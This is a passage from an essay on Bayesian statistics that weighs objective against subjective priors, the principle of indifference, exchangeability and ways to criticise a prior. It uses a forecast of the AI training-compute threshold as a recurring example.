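Berger admits that objective priors have drawbacks. They depend on the model and even on the question, so his preferred prior for estimating μ differs from the one for estimating μ/σ. They can also lead to incoherent betting odds. Suppose an instrument measures θ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and it reads x. Almost any objective method gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is below x. If an opponent bets at even odds that θ is below x whenever x is positive, and above x whenever x is negative, she has a better than even chance of winning whatever θ is. If θ is 1, for example, she wins about 66% of the time, so she is practically certain to make money over many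 rounds.

Berger replies that coherence in betting is too strict a requirement when the aim is to communicate information. He adds that subjectivists are not coherent in practice either. Nobody can state infinitely many probabilities, so a statistician elicits a few from an expert and fills in the rest with a convenient curve. If she had asked different questions in the same amount of time, she would almost certainly have ended up with a different prior.

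His defence covers only priors that statisticians have studied carefully. He calls the casual use of flat or vague priors "pseudo-Bayes", and two of his warnings apply to the compute forecast. One is that if the data are too weak to produce a usable posterior from a flat prior over an unlimited range, cutting off the range at some large value does not solve the problem, because the answer will depend heavily on the cut-off. If the forecaster raises her upper limit from 10^32 to 10^35 FLOP, the probability that the threshold is below 10^29 falls from 50% to 33% under her log-uniform prior, and from 0.1% to 0.0001% under her flat prior.

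Berger also warns against transforming a quantity and then putting a flat prior on the new scale. He says this amounts to choosing a subjective prior and hiding the fact. By his standard, spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of compute does not make a prior objective.

### The replies to Berger

Goldstein (2006), in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, accepts neutral priors as a convenience but objects to calling the results objective. People normally call a judgement objective if the evidence for it would convince any rational person, and leaving personal opinions out of a calculation does not ensure that. Berger had defended the word partly because it carries weight outside statistics. Goldstein replies that a money-back guarantee would carry weight too, but customers would be angry to find there was no refund. He prefers to call methods that use default priors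 "formal Bayes". He would accept "objective" for a conclusion that follows from any reasonable prior. When the data are too weak for that, he gives no special status to the answer from a default prior.

Goldstein also doubts that good average performance settles what to believe in a particular case. If someone tells him she has calculated a 95% confidence interval but doesn't show it to him, he will be 95% sure that it contains the true value. Once he sees the interval, he may change his mind, and he certainly will if it is empty. Or suppose that evidence about related drugs suggests that a new drug is dangerous, but a test that ignores this evidence passes it. He doubts that a regulator who knew this would license the drug on the grounds that the test's mistakes average out.

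Fienberg (2006), in *Does it Make Sense to be an "Objective Bayesian"?*, argues that nothing in objective Bayesian theory compares with the axioms of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage. He thinks this is why every proposed rule for choosing a prior fails somewhere, and he cites a Dutch book that Eaton and Freedman constructed against Jeffreys's prior for a covariance matrix, the table of how several quantities vary together. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Berger answers that statisticians had known for roughly 30 years that this prior was bad and were finding better ones. That is a fair defence of the research, but it also means statisticians had to judge the rule by its results.

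The two sides disagree less about Fienberg's other main point, that the likelihood is subjective too. When Mosteller and Wallace investigated who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers, changing their model of word counts shifted the odds for several papers. Berger agrees that the choice of model usually affects the answer more than the prior does.

O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, calls objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admits his language is inflammatory. But he considers weakly informative (deliberately vague) priors essential in practice, as long as nobody overstates their role. According to Berger, O'Hagan uses them to approximate the subjective analysis he would do if he could. Berger thinks others abuse this defence by choosing vague priors that specialists know to be terrible and calling them subjective.

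Berger and Goldstein may differ little in practice when there are plenty of data. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought it very likely that they would reach similar conclusions from the same data. They disagree more when data are scarce. Berger believes that a good default analysis still has a special meaning then, because it shows what one can learn from the data assuming minimal prior information. Even if he is right, the result depends on that assumption. A person who knows more, or who has to make a decision, may have good reason not to adopt the resulting probability as her own, and Berger also expects decision problems to involve more subjective judgement.

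### Priors as adjustable parts of a model

In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015) write that a prior can do more than express a belief. An analyst may use one to regularize her estimates, so that they don't swing too much with noise in the data. For example, some regression methods assume that most effects are zero. Social scientists may not believe this of any society, but the assumption can still give them more stable results. An analyst may also choose an extreme prior to see how much her conclusions change, or one that penalizes complicated models because simple ones are easier to act on. Gelman and Hennig want analysts to justify such choices by explaining how they serve the aims of the research, and do not accept "that is our belief" as a justification.

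They also object that a subjectivist cannot abandon her prior when the data make it look wrong. Suppose she judges a series of trials exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability, and then observes twenty zeros, twenty ones and ten more zeros. Most people would suspect that the order matters. But if she gave that possibility zero probability beforehand, Bayes's rule cannot make her suspect it now, and she can drop the assumption only by violating coherence. A subjectivist can reply that she was never completely sure of exchangeability. That is probably true, but it means the prior she wrote down was not quite her belief.

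An analyst who treats her prior as part of a model can test it and replace it if it fits badly. This is closer to how statisticians work, and it is a good reason to give up the claim that every prior is a belief. But testing a prior requires data, so the approach offers less protection against a bad prior when she has hardly any.

### Believing a prior and acting on it

The person on the scale does not believe her prior, and Mossman need not have believed his. But the person who acts on a probability is often not the one who calculated it. Whether she is committed to the prior behind it depends on what she does with the probability, not on whether the analyst believed the prior.

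Bayes's rule shows what those commitments are. The posterior odds on a claim equal its prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose the forecaster makes an observation that is five times as probable for any threshold below 10^29 FLOP as for any threshold above it. Her probability of a threshold below 10^29 rises from 50% to 83% if her prior was log-uniform, and from 0.1% to 0.5% if it was flat in compute. A planner who accepts the factor of five and is willing to bet at 83% must, if coherent, have thought the two ranges equally likely beforehand. I. J. Good used Bayes's rule backwards in this way, and his method works just as well when the planner has borrowed the 83% from the forecaster, whether she believed her prior or took it from an international committee.

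Acting on the result commits a person to much less when there is a lot of data. Someone who trusts the scale need not accept a 50% chance that her weight is negative, because any prior that is fairly smooth over ordinary human weights would give practically the same answer. With weaker data, fewer priors give the same answer, and with no data, the answer is just the prior. *The Prior* (2017) describes experts who built a predictive index from judgement, with no data and none expected soon. All they had was something like a prior, and they tested it intensively before accepting it.

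A conventional prior can cause problems even when some data are available. In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), Gelman says that probabilities derived from noninformative priors are valid given the prior, but that they usually make no sense unconditionally and tend to be too strong. For example, if an estimated effect is one standard error above zero, a flat prior gives an 84% probability that the true effect is positive, or odds of more than 5 to 1. Someone who expects effects to be small might instead use a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation half as large as the standard error. Her probability would be 67%, or odds of about 2 to 1. If she bet at 5 to 1 because the flat prior is conventional, she would be accepting worse odds than her own opinion justifies.

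An institution can sometimes have good reason to adopt a prior as a convention. A regulator that judges hundreds of drugs might adopt a default prior because it keeps the error rate low and companies cannot manipulate it. The regulator is then committed to a policy and can defend that policy by its record. But Draper (2006) warns in *Coherence and calibration* that vague priors only sometimes help make probabilities match observed frequencies, depending on one's judgement about how past and future observations are related. The forecaster is in a weaker position than the regulator, because the capability will appear for the first time only once. She could appeal to the compute thresholds of earlier capabilities, but she would have to decide which are similar enough to count.

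When a forecast is based on few data and published as a probability to act on, the subjectivists are therefore right that using it commits the user to the prior as a belief, even if the forecaster never believed it. The forecaster can still use a log-uniform prior as a convention if she states the result conditionally, by saying that if every tenfold range between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP is equally likely, the probability of a threshold below 10^29 is 50%. A planner who wants to act on the 50% must first decide whether she accepts that these ranges are equally likely.

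## Whether equal credence needs a justification

Suppose a planner agrees with the forecaster's log-uniform prior and thinks each tenfold range between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP is equally likely. Her colleague puts half of his credence on the range from 10^28 to 10^29. Many people would ask the colleague for his reasons but wouldn't ask the planner why her credences are equal.

Subjectivists hold that coherence permits equal credence but never requires it, and that equal credence needs neither more nor less defence than any other coherent credence. They do not require a reason for giving two hypotheses unequal probabilities before seeing any data, whereas Jeffreys, according to Kass and Wasserman, required a definite one.

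Accepting the subjectivist claim does not excuse anyone from giving reasons. If the planner wants others to act on her forecast, she may have a lot to explain, but so does her colleague. Either of them can offer the defence "I had no reason to do otherwise."

### Probability and formal logic

The classic source of the opposing view is Keynes, who held that probability is a logical relation between propositions, so that a given body of evidence supports a conclusion to a definite degree whatever anybody thinks. In a review of Keynes's book, Ramsey (1922) compared him to a surveyor who worries that his estimates of mountain heights may be wrong, and so decides that heights are relative to surveyors' instruments. Ramsey also noted that Keynes himself had shown that the usual form of the principle of indifference leads to contradictions. Keynes had tried to repair the principle by stating more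 carefully when it applies.

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Ramsey added that he did not perceive the logical relations Keynes described. He suspected that other people didn't either, because they agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* calls this argument psychological. The argument is not conclusive, since people also disagree about hard sums, which have right answers.

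Ramsey's better argument was that he no longer needed the principle of indifference. He had derived the laws of probability as conditions of consistency among a person's degrees of belief. People use formal logic to work out what follows from their premises, not to choose the premises, and Ramsey wanted the logic of probability to work the same way. A man about to draw a ball from an urn may start with any consistent expectations of white or black, but those expectations then commit him to others. Ramsey thought it a great advantage to remove the principle from formal logic, because he doubted that anyone could state purely logical conditions for using it. He proposed a separate standard for judging how sensible a person's starting expectations are.

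In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first edition 1954) called views like Keynes's "necessary". He described a necessary view as an extreme version of his own, with so many added criteria of consistency that they leave no room for individual judgement. The dispute is then whether enough such criteria exist. Savage knew of none that would remove the need for judgement. He noted that Keynes ended his book not fully satisfied, and that Carnap regarded his own system as only a step towards a satisfactory one. Savage suspected that they were attempting the impossible, but he admitted that he could not say why, and said he would welcome any further criterion of reasonableness that anyone proposed.

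The claim that equal credence is "never required" is therefore a challenge rather than a theorem. De Finetti similarly said that the subjective theory adds no restrictions of its own and ignores those that other theories demand. Anyone who wants to require equal credence has to supply the restriction and argue for it.

### Symmetry as a judgement

The traditional argument for the restriction comes from gambling. Three dice can land in 216 ways, if we keep track of which die shows which number. Suppose somebody has an argument that 1, 2, 3 is more probable than 6, 3, 4. If her information about the dice is symmetrical, she can rewrite the argument to show that 6, 3, 4 is more probable than 1, 2, 3. Then neither argument can be any good, so the two results must be equally probable.

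Savage objects that people's information is rarely so symmetrical. A gambler usually has some experience of dice and of the people who make and handle them, including cheats. Long experiments with dice, coins and cards have always found some bias. It can also be hard to tell what the symmetry is. The eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert is supposed to have argued that two tosses of a fair coin produce at least one head with probability 2/3, because heads may come on the first toss, on the second, or not at all. Most people would call this a mistake, since the correct answer is 3/4.

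Savage was more troubled by another case, in which an urn contains two balls and we know only that each is black or white. If the three possible contents (two white, two black, one of each) are equally likely, the probability of one of each is 1/3. But if we imagine drawing the balls in order, there are four possibilities, and treating those as equally likely gives 1/2. Savage left the conflict unresolved and took it as a reason to doubt that we can neatly separate the things a person knows from the things she knows nothing about.

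Savage still thought symmetry important. Very different people agree that the faces of a well-made die are about equally likely, and experimenters rely on this agreement when they assign treatments at random. But Savage saw no way to define when such agreement occurs, so he did not make it an axiom. For him, someone who gives the faces equal probability has made a judgement about the die, and other people usually share that judgement because they know similar things about dice.

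Some of these judgements are very firm. Savage imagines a person who thinks all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also thinks that four or five heads in the five tosses are more probable than heads on the first two. These opinions are inconsistent, because the first implies probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32. Savage would keep the 32 equal probabilities and give up the other opinion, and he expected his readers to do the same. The axioms would equally allow a person to give up the equal probabilities instead. He counted this as a shortcoming of his theory, which cannot represent a person being surer of one opinion than of another. Equal credence about coins therefore has a special standing in practice, but that standing comes from what people know about coins, and nobody has comparable experience with the compute thresholds of new capabilities.

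### Exchangeability and ten failures

De Finetti found a weaker judgement of symmetry, exchangeability, that is useful in many more situations. A person who judges three trials exchangeable thinks the order of the results irrelevant, so she gives success–failure–failure the same probability as failure–failure–success. She need not think that success and failure are equally likely or that the trials are independent.

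D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability*, gives an example with six boxes that look the same. Each holds five balls, and the number of white ones is 0 in one box, 1 in the next, and so on up to 5. Someone picks a box at random, draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The probability that the first ball is white is 50%. If it is white, the probability that the second is white rises to 73%, because the first draw has made the boxes with many white balls more likely. The draws are exchangeable, since their order doesn't matter, but they are not independent, since each one gives information about the next. The 73% is an average of the proportions of white balls in the six boxes, weighted by how likely each box now seems. D'Agostini stresses that it is not a property of any box, since in the long run the chosen box will yield white balls about 0, 20, 40, 60,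 80 or 100% of the time.

De Finetti's representation theorem states that a person who judges an endless series of trials exchangeable has probabilities of this form, even when there are no boxes. She can describe her opinion as if somebody had picked a success rate at random from some distribution and then run independent trials at that rate. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes these probabilities as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. The distribution of success rates serves as a prior, and her probabilities for the trials determine it.

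This allowed de Finetti to talk about an unknown chance without believing in one. Savage gives the example of a statistician who says she does not know a coin's chance of heads but is sure it is at most 1/2. She could say instead that she judges the tosses exchangeable and that, for every n, her probability of n heads in a row is at most 1/2^n. The two statements are equivalent, but the second refers only to her credences about tosses.

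The theorem guarantees that the person has a distribution over success rates, but it doesn't restrict that distribution's shape. Suppose a new drug has failed to help any of the first ten patients, and two doctors judge the patients exchangeable. The doctors can still disagree about the probability that it helps the eleventh, because they may have started with different distributions.

The first doctor started with a uniform prior on the success rate p. Her probability of ten failures in a row was the average of (1 − p)^10 over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/11. By the same calculation, her probability of eleven failures in a row was 1/12. After ten failures, her probability of another was therefore (1/12)/(1/11), or 11/12, and her probability of a success was 1/12. This follows Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n +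 2) after s successes in n trials.

The second doctor started with Jeffreys's prior, proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. This prior gives the formula (s + 1/2)/(n + 1), so his probability that the drug helps the eleventh patient is 1/22. Both doctors are coherent, have seen the same ten patients, and treated success and failure alike at the start.

Both doctors can say that they began with equal credence. If we write p as the square of the sine of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, the second doctor's prior is uniform over the angle. According to Kass and Wasserman, Jeffreys used the flat prior on p when testing a hypothesis about a probability, although his general rule for estimation gives the second doctor's prior.

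Two more people could give success and failure equal credence on a single trial and still hold very different opinions about the drug. One might be certain that the success rate is 1/2. The other might be certain that the drug helps either everybody or nobody, and think the two equally likely. Savage imagined a similar case, in which a man is sure that a penny always falls heads or always falls tails.

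| Prior on the success rate | Success on first trial | After one failure | After ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Jeffreys's prior | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/22 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The two answers to Savage's urn puzzle reappear in the first two rows. With two trials, someone certain that the rate is 1/2 gives each of the four ordered results a probability of 1/4, so exactly one success has a probability of 1/2. With the uniform prior, zero, one and two successes are equally likely, so exactly one success has a probability of 1/3.

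The first row raises a problem for anyone who wants to make equal credence compulsory. The most literal way to apply the principle of indifference is to give every possible sequence of results the same probability, but someone who does this never learns from experience. After ten failures, or a thousand, she still gives the next trial a 1/2 probability of success. To avoid this, an objective Bayesian has to apply the principle to something else, such as the number of successes or the success rate, and justify that choice. Forecasters face the same choice when they treat past years of AI research as failed trials.

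### Should the same evidence support the same credence?

The two doctors are a problem for subjectivists if the uniqueness thesis is true. This is the view that rational credence depends only on evidence and that each body of evidence supports each claim to exactly one degree. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading objective Bayesian, thought it an elementary requirement of consistency that two people with the same prior information assign the same prior probabilities.

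D'Agostini, who received criticisms of this kind from objective Bayesian colleagues, calls the demand naive and of little practical relevance. He argues that no two people ever have the same information, because no two brains are identical. He also asks whether the state of complete ignorance occurs at conception or at birth, and how much is already coded in our DNA. His argument helps explain why real people's priors differ, but it does not answer Jaynes, whose requirement applies only if two people have the same information. The doctors could compare notes, find no relevant difference in what they know, and still disagree, with one at 1/12 and the other at 1/22.

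A more direct reply is permissivism, the view that one body of evidence can allow several rational responses. Roger White attacked it in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) by imagining pills that produce beliefs. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She then seems to have no reason to weigh the evidence, since she could swallow a pill at random and end up with a permitted belief either way.

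Permissivists answer that a person does not regard her own way of weighing evidence as interchangeable with the alternatives. One compute forecaster has a credence of 50% in a threshold below 10^29 FLOP, and another has a credence of 0.1%. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, the first expects an inaccuracy of 0.25 from her own credence and about 0.5 from his. The second expects about 0.001 from his own and 0.25 from hers. Each would therefore expect to do worse by swapping credences or choosing one at random.

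This answers the charge that a permissivist must think her own opinion arbitrary, and it shows that she can consistently keep her opinion. But any coherent person can say the same, however strange her prior, so the reply gives nobody else a reason to trust her.

White returned to the subject in "Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence" to defend the principle of indifference. He calls two claims evidentially symmetrical for a person if her evidence supports neither more than the other, and he holds that she should then be equally confident in both. It does sound odd to say, "My evidence favours neither, but I am surer of this one."

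White also has an ingenious reply to the paradoxes about scales, which we can restate for the compute example. Let A be the claim that the threshold lies between 10^26 and 10^29 FLOP, and B the claim that it lies between 10^29 and 10^32. Let C be the claim that it lies between 10^29 and just under 2 × 10^29, a range exactly as wide in FLOP as A's. A and B look symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, and A and C look symmetrical on the plain scale. If both judgements are correct, B and C must be symmetrical too. But C covers only a small part of B, so the evidence surely supports B more. This contradiction arises without any assumption about credences, so White blames the judgements of symmetry and not the principle of indifference.

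The argument does seem to show that the principle does not lead to contradiction. But the forecaster still knows that at least one of her two judgements of symmetry is wrong, and she cannot use the principle to find out which. She must first decide whether her evidence is symmetric over equal ratios or over equal differences. A subjectivist could even accept White's principle on her own terms. If she judges that nothing she knows makes A more or less likely than B, she is equally confident in both, and that equal confidence is her opinion about them.

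Jaynes argued that we can pick the scale by requiring the prior to keep its form whenever a change of units leaves the problem looking the same. For a quantity that can be any positive number, this leads to the 1/x density that Jeffreys used. But the forecaster's problem does not look the same in other units. Counted in thousands of operations, her range of 10^26 to 10^32 becomes 10^23 to 10^29, so the problem would look the same only if she had no idea of the range. Without a range, the area under 1/x is infinite, and the prior doesn't define a probability that the threshold is below 10^29. She can put her end points back and keep the 1/x shape, but then she is relying on her own view that ratios are what matter.

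### Coherent but absurd priors

Many people find a different objection more persuasive. Someone could be 99% sure, for no reason, that the threshold lies between 3.0 × 10^29 and 3.1 × 10^29 FLOP. Someone else could grow more confident in a drug with every patient it fails to help. If both people are coherent, the objector says, rationality must require more than coherence, and the principle of indifference is an obvious candidate for the missing requirement.

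Exchangeability deals with part of this problem. If a doctor judges an endless series of patients exchangeable, a run of failures can never raise her probability that the next patient will benefit, whatever her distribution over success rates. Each failure shifts weight from high rates to low ones or leaves the weights unchanged. She could grow more hopeful with each failure only if she thought the order of the results mattered, as she might if each patient received a larger dose than the last. But coherence does not require anyone to accept exchangeability, and exchangeability does not address the case of the man with the narrow range.

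Ramsey accepted that consistency is not enough, and wanted a "human logic" that would also assess the habits by which people form beliefs. He judged a habit by how well it works. His example was a man who concludes that any yellow toadstool he sees is unwholesome. The best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. We can praise or blame the habit according to how close the degree of belief it produces is to that proportion.

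We can assess the doctors' priors in the same way. If about 5% of drugs that fail with their first ten patients help the eleventh, starting from Jeffreys's prior is a better habit for doctors than starting from a uniform one. If the figure is 8%, the uniform prior is the better habit. Ramsey's standard favours equal credence only where the possibilities occur about equally often, as they do with dice.

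Judging a belief by the track record of the habit behind it is harder when the event will happen only once. The man with the narrow range will be right or wrong about one threshold, and his critic has to decide which habit his belief is an example of. "Being 99% sure of narrow ranges without evidence" is probably a bad habit by any reasonable count, but "being uniform in the logarithm of compute" has hardly any record to examine. The critic can also object that his prior conflicts with his other opinions.

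Even if rationality requires more than coherence, as the objector claims, that doesn't mean it requires equal credence. If we dismiss the man with the narrow range as absurd, we still have the flat prior, the log-uniform prior and many bell curves left, and some people would dismiss the flat prior as absurd too.

### Accuracy, caution and the choice of cases

In "Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference" (2016), Richard Pettigrew defends the principle of indifference without appealing to evidential support. He starts from the idea that credences should be accurate, and adds that people who have no evidence yet should choose the credences whose worst possible inaccuracy is smallest.

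When exactly one of three possibilities is true, we can measure the inaccuracy of someone's credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth. Someone who gives each possibility a credence of 1/3 has an inaccuracy of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.67, whichever is true. Someone with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a much lower inaccuracy of 0.38 if the first possibility is true, but 0.98 if the third is. Any departure from equality lowers some credence below 1/3 and makes the worst case worse, so the rule of minimizing worst-case inaccuracy selects only equal credences.

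The mathematics is sound, but the rule is disputed. A person who follows it looks only at the worst outcome, however much she could gain elsewhere. This is extremely cautious, and people are not usually thought irrational for choosing careers or investments less cautiously. Pettigrew later moved away from the rule. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), he allows people to have different attitudes to the risk of being inaccurate, and concludes that rationality permits them a range of priors. Accuracy then supports equal credence for someone very averse to that risk, which is close to what a subjectivist would say.

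The argument also requires the forecaster to supply a list of possibilities. If she lists two, a threshold below 10^29 FLOP and a threshold above it, the rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If she splits the upper part at 10^31, the list has three possibilities, and the probability of a threshold below 10^29 falls to 1/3. If she instead divides the whole range into a thousand intervals of equal width in FLOP, that probability falls to about 0.1%. The rule minimizes the worst case for whichever list she supplies, so it can't be used to choose the list.

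Jon Williamson's objective Bayesianism is more flexible because it gives evidence a larger role. In *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010), he proposes that credences should obey the laws of probability, be calibrated to the evidence about chances, and otherwise stay close to equal across the basic possibilities. He defends this last norm, which he calls equivocation, partly on grounds of caution, since extreme credences tend to lead to riskier actions.

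Suppose a doctor knows that a disease returns in 20% to 40% of patients like hers. If she considers two possibilities, that it returns or that it does not, the closest she can get to equal credence is 40% for recurrence. Now suppose she divides patients who stay well into those with side effects and those without. The evidence allows equal credence in the resulting three possibilities, so her credence in recurrence drops to about 33%, although she has learned nothing new about it.

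A subjectivist should find calibration the easiest part of this to accept, and moderate subjectivists already accept something like it when they match their credences to known chances. Calibration also excludes many absurd priors without relying on indifference. The problem of scales returns with the equivocation norm. Williamson accepts that the norm's result depends on the language in which a person describes the possibilities, but he suggests that a language can carry information about the world, because people develop terms that help them predict things. On that view, a forecaster who thinks in powers of ten because AI researchers do would have some basis for a log-uniform prior. She would still need to show that the researchers' habit reflects how capabilities depend on compute, and not just the difficulty of fitting six powers of ten onto an ordinary chart.

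## How one person's prior can be criticised by another

Subjectivists say that a person may hold any coherent prior without justifying it, but they still expect an analyst to defend the prior she uses. These positions are compatible because coherence only requires that a person's beliefs not contradict each other, which gives nobody else a reason to share them. The man who is 99% sure that the compute threshold lies in one very narrow range may be coherent, but a planner who hears this learns only what he believes and nothing about AI itself.

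### Permission and persuasion

In *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, Kadane (2006) argued against Berger that an author who admits her model is personal has to persuade readers that her assumptions are reasonable, or they will stop reading. He contrasted her with an author who claims objectivity, who he said tries to coerce readers into consenting without justifying anything.

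The author owes her readers this defence only because she wants something from them. She need not explain to anyone a prior she uses to make her own decisions. Goldstein similarly says that a client may accept an expert's decisions on trust, but "a scientist cannot simply claim to be correct". She has to justify her prior and report how much opinion varies among her colleagues.

Kadane's complaint applies more to the word "objective" than to Berger's work. When Berger recommended Jeffreys priors to the psychiatrist Mossman, he tested them on simulated data and reported the error rates, which gave a reason anyone can check. Calling a prior "personal" can also end a discussion too early. Berger thinks that analysts who call terrible vague priors subjective are using the word to avoid criticism, and in his more provocative moments he calls objective Bayesians the only true subjectivists. An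 analyst is entitled to hold a prior, but answering every question with "that is my prior" gives others no reason to share it.

A coherent prior doesn't break the rules of probability, so a critic has to argue from something the person who holds it already accepts, or from facts that person will accept once they see them.

### Conflicts with the author's other credences

Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, gives an example of credences that conflict. Someone thinks the next person through a door is more likely to be a non-white woman than a non-white man, and more likely to be a white woman than a white man, but also more likely to be a man than a woman. If she gives non-white women 15% and non-white men 10%, and white women 40% and white men 35%, she has given women 55% in total, so she cannot consistently think a man is more likely.

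Other conflicts are harder to find. Our forecaster with the log-uniform prior is 50% sure that the threshold is below 10^29 FLOP. Suppose she is also 90% sure that somebody will complete a training run of at least 10^29 FLOP by 2035, but gives only a 20% probability that the capability will appear by then. If any run above the threshold produces the capability, these probabilities are inconsistent. She gives 50% to a threshold of 10^29 FLOP or more and 10% to there being no run that large by 2035. The probability that at least one of these is true is at most 60%, so she should give at least 40% to the capability appearing by 2035.

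The critic needed no opinion about AI to find this inconsistency. But he cannot tell her which number to change, just as Savage could not learn from the sure-thing principle which of his two preferences to reverse. She may raise the 20%, lower the 90%, or decide that she never believed the log-uniform prior. She may also deny that a large enough run is sufficient, and then the critic has at least learned what she means by a threshold.

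### Implausible predictions

People often have no firm opinion about a parameter but can easily judge a prediction. To turn a prior into a prediction, we calculate the probability of an observable result for each value of the parameter, then average these probabilities, weighting each by the prior.

The two doctors who disagreed about a new drug can do this before they treat anyone. The first doctor's uniform prior on the success rate gives every number of successes among ten patients, from none to all ten, the same probability of 1/11. This doctor was therefore 9% sure that the drug would help all ten patients and 18% sure that it would help at least nine. The second doctor, who used Jeffreys's prior, was 18% sure of the first outcome and 27% sure of the second. A colleague who knows that drugs for this disease hardly ever help nine patients in ten can object to both priors. The doctors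 may well agree, although neither saw anything wrong with the curve of their own prior.

Once there are data, we can also ask how surprising they are under the prior. The statistician George Box proposed calculating the probability the prior gives to a result at least as surprising as the one observed. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, applied this check to seven trials of corticosteroids in hospital patients with COVID-19. For each trial, they used the other six as the prior. They measured effects by the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is zero if the treatment makes no difference and negative if it reduces deaths.

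For RECOVERY, by far the largest trial, the effect predicted from the other six was −0.26, and the observed effect was −0.53. Given the uncertainty in both figures, a gap at least this large had a probability of 22%, so there was little conflict. The most surprising result came from a trial of only 29 patients, in which six of the 15 patients on steroids and two of the other 14 died. Its probability was 5%, which isn't very alarming, since seven independent checks would produce at least one figure that low about 30% of the time.

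A very low probability would show that the prior and the data conflict, but either could be wrong. The forecaster has no such data yet, so her critics have to rely on the doctors' version of the check, which works only if she also finds the prediction hard to believe.

### Good's imagined results

I. J. Good's "device of imaginary results", which we used earlier to work out a person's prior from her reaction to forty correct card guesses, can also test a stated prior. The critic asks the person who stated it what she would believe after an imagined result, works back to the prior odds her answer implies, and compares them with the odds she stated.

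The man with the narrow range claims to be 99% sure, which is odds of 99 to 1. A critic asks how he would react to a study whose findings were ten times as probable if the threshold lay outside his range as inside it. If he says the study would leave him undecided, his prior odds were 10 to 1, a credence of about 91%. He can still insist on 99%, but then he has to say he would remain about 91% sure after the study.

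Held and colleagues describe an early version of the method from 1950, in which someone tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9 by extrasensory perception. Each correct guess multiplies the odds in favour of ESP by ten. A person who would still think ESP unlikely after three correct guesses, but likely after twenty, must have prior odds between 1 in 10^20 and 1 in 1,000. Further questions can narrow this range, and a believer and a sceptic can both answer them without first agreeing on a prior.

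Some statisticians object that the method invites cheating, because an analyst can work backwards to whatever prior gives the conclusion she wants. But her readers can do the same calculation to find how strong a prior the conclusion needs, then judge whether anything known beforehand supports it. Savage accepted arguments from prior to conclusion and from conclusion back to prior, so neither the analyst's stated prior nor her reaction to the imagined result automatically takes precedence.

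In the London discussion that Savage and colleagues published, Good used the method to answer an objection from the statistician David Cox. Bayesians often test for an effect by putting some probability on exactly zero and spreading the rest smoothly over other values. Cox objected that this gives almost no probability to effects that are tiny but real, and so partly prejudges the question. Good replied that a prior that is reasonable for a moderate-sized experiment may be unsuitable for an enormous one, and that imagining the enormous experiment's results would reveal this.

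In an invented case, someone guesses a million coin tosses and gets 501,500 right, three standard deviations above the average for luck. If our prior for the success rate, assuming that ESP exists, is uniform from 0 to 1, this result is about nine times as probable under luck as under ESP, so it should make us more sceptical of ESP. If the prior is instead uniform from 0.49 to 0.51, the result is nearly six times as probable under ESP as under luck. Anyone who would count this result as evidence for ESP therefore does not believe the first prior, though it might have seemed harmless for a hundred guesses. According to Good, a person who worked through enough cases might end up with "a very curious sharply peaked prior distribution".

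Savage accepted much of Cox's criticism. He said that a naive model often exaggerated his prejudice against values near zero, and so misrepresented his opinion. But he did not think this was a reason to use a method that conflicts with every prior. Cox pointed out a consequence of the model that Savage agreed he did not believe, which is how criticism of a prior ought to work for a subjectivist.

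Good acknowledged some of the method's limits. He said that thinking through all the possible results in advance might be very difficult, and that if one of them really happened, you might begin to doubt your earlier judgements. His calculations also assume an honest experiment. Most of us would suspect a trick if we heard of twenty correct digits in a row, and a trick would make that result as likely as ESP would. Someone who began by thinking a trick a thousand times as likely as ESP would still think so afterwards.

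People can also leave an explanation off the list because they have not thought of it. Savage suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to cover cases such as californium, whose melting point one might try to estimate when it might not melt at all. Savage and colleagues record G. A. Barnard's reply that nobody knows how probable the data are under "something else". The compute forecaster has the same problem, because the capability may depend so much on data or algorithms that no single compute threshold exists. She can say that her prior assumes there is one, but a reader who doubts this needs to know how much credence she gives that assumption.

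### Evidence left out

Draper describes a case in which critics corrected a trial result by adding evidence that the original analysis had left out. In 1992 researchers in Scotland reported a trial of anistreplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in 311 heart attack patients. The death rate was 49% lower among patients who received the drug. Stuart Pocock and David Spiegelhalter doubted that later research would find so large a reduction, because trials of chemically similar drugs had mostly found much smaller effects. They based a prior on those trials, combined it with the Scottish data, and predicted a reduction of about 27% for this class of drugs. Eight years later, a review of the evidence put it at about 17%.

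Pocock and Spiegelhalter's prediction was ten points too high, compared with 32 points for the Scottish figure of 49%. One success does not prove that a prior based on related evidence always improves a forecast. But their objection in 1992 was good whatever happened later, because anyone who took the 49% at face value was ignoring trials they could have looked up.

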